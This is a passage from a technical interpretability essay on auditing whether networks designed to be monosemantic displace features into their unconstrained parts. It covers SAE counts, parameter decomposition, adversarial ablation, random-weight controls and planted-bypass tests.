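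Because of these problems, a single SAE count is almost no evidence of superposition, let alone displacement. A difference in counts between two networks is more informative if it persists across SAE types, sizes and seeds, and if the extra features match those missing from the constrained part. For a concept bottleneck model, leakage scores can supplement the counts, since the named concepts provide a reference that doesn't depend on an SAE.

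Parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a four-layer model, gives a different kind of count and works the same way for attention and MLPs. In their model, about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were ever in use, and about 205 mattered at a typical token. Comparing such counts between a constrained network and its control would not require a different tool for each component. The method has limitations, though. Bushnaq and colleagues left out the embeddings, and some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when their input was strongly positive and the other when strongly negative.

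### Ablate many different subsets

The usual way to test whether a few constrained neurons alone explain a behaviour is to remove everything else in the network at once. A wrong explanation can pass this test if the effects of the removed parts cancel out. If one attention head raises the score of the right answer by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, although the network depends on each.

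Research on parameter decomposition has led to a stricter test. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced this kind of decomposition. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a version that removes randomly chosen pieces, and the 2026 method also removes pieces chosen by an adversary. Each piece $i$ has an importance $g_i$ between 0 and 1 on a given input, and the test multiplies the piece by a number $m_i$ with

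$$g_i \le m_i \le 1.$$

The method always keeps a piece with importance 1, but it may keep a piece with importance 0, remove it or weaken it by any amount. The output should hardly change whichever combination it uses. There are too many combinations to try, so the method draws some at random and finds others by gradient ascent, adjusting the $m_i$ to make the output as wrong as possible.

The combinations matter because an explanation can pass the usual test perfectly and reveal nothing about the network. For example, it could invent a new set of weights for every training example, each chosen to give the right output on that example. This explanation would fail once the test left some of the other examples' weights switched on.

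An auditor would give importance 1 to the neurons in the proposed explanation and 0 to everything else, including the attention heads. If removing some of the heads changes the answer, the explanation omits something that the unconstrained part does. The auditor would again need the control to tell whether the constraint put it there. In a large network, the effectiveness of virtual weights could help the auditor decide which connections to test first.

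Random removal is a gentler test than adversarial removal. In the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, it raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. Adversarial removal changed the predictions much more, as measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are unchanged.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
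| 320 | 40.2 |

A strong enough adversary can break even a correct explanation, so the last row doesn't show that the decomposition is useless. Suppose 10,000 irrelevant pieces each shift a score by 0.01, half up and half down. Removing a random half changes the score by around 0.5, but an adversary that removes only the 5,000 pieces that shift it up changes it by 50.

Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by making the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of text. Accidental effects push in different directions on different inputs, so they are harder to exploit together, while a pathway that the network uses should still show up. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness an explanation needs, but they suggest requiring it for the ablations that someone might realistically want to perform. For an audit, it seems sensible to report the damage at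 several search strengths for both networks.

### Test the audit itself

The remaining controls check whether the tools return negative and positive results when they should. A nonsense task like Drori's is one of the easiest to run. The auditor should compare its circuit with the circuit for a real task, because a small circuit for the real task means little if the nonsense circuit is just as small.

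For a random-weights control, the auditor randomises both networks, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix as Heap and colleagues did, and repeats the feature counts. If the constrained network's stream still appears to have more features than the control network's, the architecture or the SAE must be producing the gap, because training can't have displaced features in a randomised network. If the gap disappears, the result is less conclusive, because the gap between the trained networks could still reflect some learned difference other than displacement.

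Neither control tests whether the audit would detect displacement. To test that, someone has to build a network with a known bypass and give it to auditors who don't know where the bypass is. The Sparse Transformer would be a good starting point, because its neurons are known and Korznikov and colleagues have already copied a whole sparse layer into a dense one with an eighth as many neurons. The builders could do this on a smaller scale by removing 200 neurons from a sparse layer and training an unconstrained block of 25 neurons to reproduce their combined output. The remaining sparse neurons would stay as monosemantic as before, the loss should barely change, and the builders would know which 200 features had moved and where.

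A second network should have a block of 200 neurons that exactly copies the removed neurons. Features have moved into this block too, but without mixing, so a good audit would detect relocation and no added superposition. Varying the number of features and how often they occur would show how small a bypass the audit can detect.

An audit that finds the planted block could still miss bypasses that arise in training, because training might spread displaced features thinly over every head and layer instead of keeping them in one place. Failure would be easier to interpret, since an audit that misses 200 features in a separate block has little chance of finding them spread across the network.

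### Steps already tried on networks designed to be monosemantic

Researchers have tried parts of most of these steps, but never all of them on one network.

| Step | Closest attempt | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| list the places | Gao and colleagues noted which parts of their weight-sparse models stay dense | measurements of features in those parts |
| sample all activations | Elhage and colleagues did so for SoLU, before and after LayerNorm | blinded raters, a control, more than one neuron counted |
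| remove weak activations | Bagiński and colleagues ablated small activations in a one-layer SoLU model | removing them together, a control |
| fix or remove normalisation | Drori froze the scales in pruned weight-sparse models | replacing SoLU's extra LayerNorm |
| compare feature counts | Korznikov and colleagues fitted an SAE and a transcoder to one sparse MLP layer | the residual stream and heads, the same fits in the control |
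| ablate many subsets | Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside a circuit with its average, all at once | random and adversarial subsets |
| nonsense task | Drori, on weight-sparse models | other designs |
| random weights | none known | everything |
| planted bypass | none known | everything |

Bereska and colleagues list SoLU among the ways to constrain superposition in future experiments, though they are interested in whether constraining superposition makes networks harder to fool.

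Obtaining the missing feature counts would not take much compute. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor for each SAE on a model with a 2,304-dimensional stream, and the Sparse Transformer's stream has 256 dimensions. It can be measured after the embedding and after each of the five layers. Testing three SAE sizes at these six points, in both the sparse model and its loss-matched control, would require 36 SAEs. Training more copies of both models would take more compute, and it would be needed because all the published ones share a single random seed.
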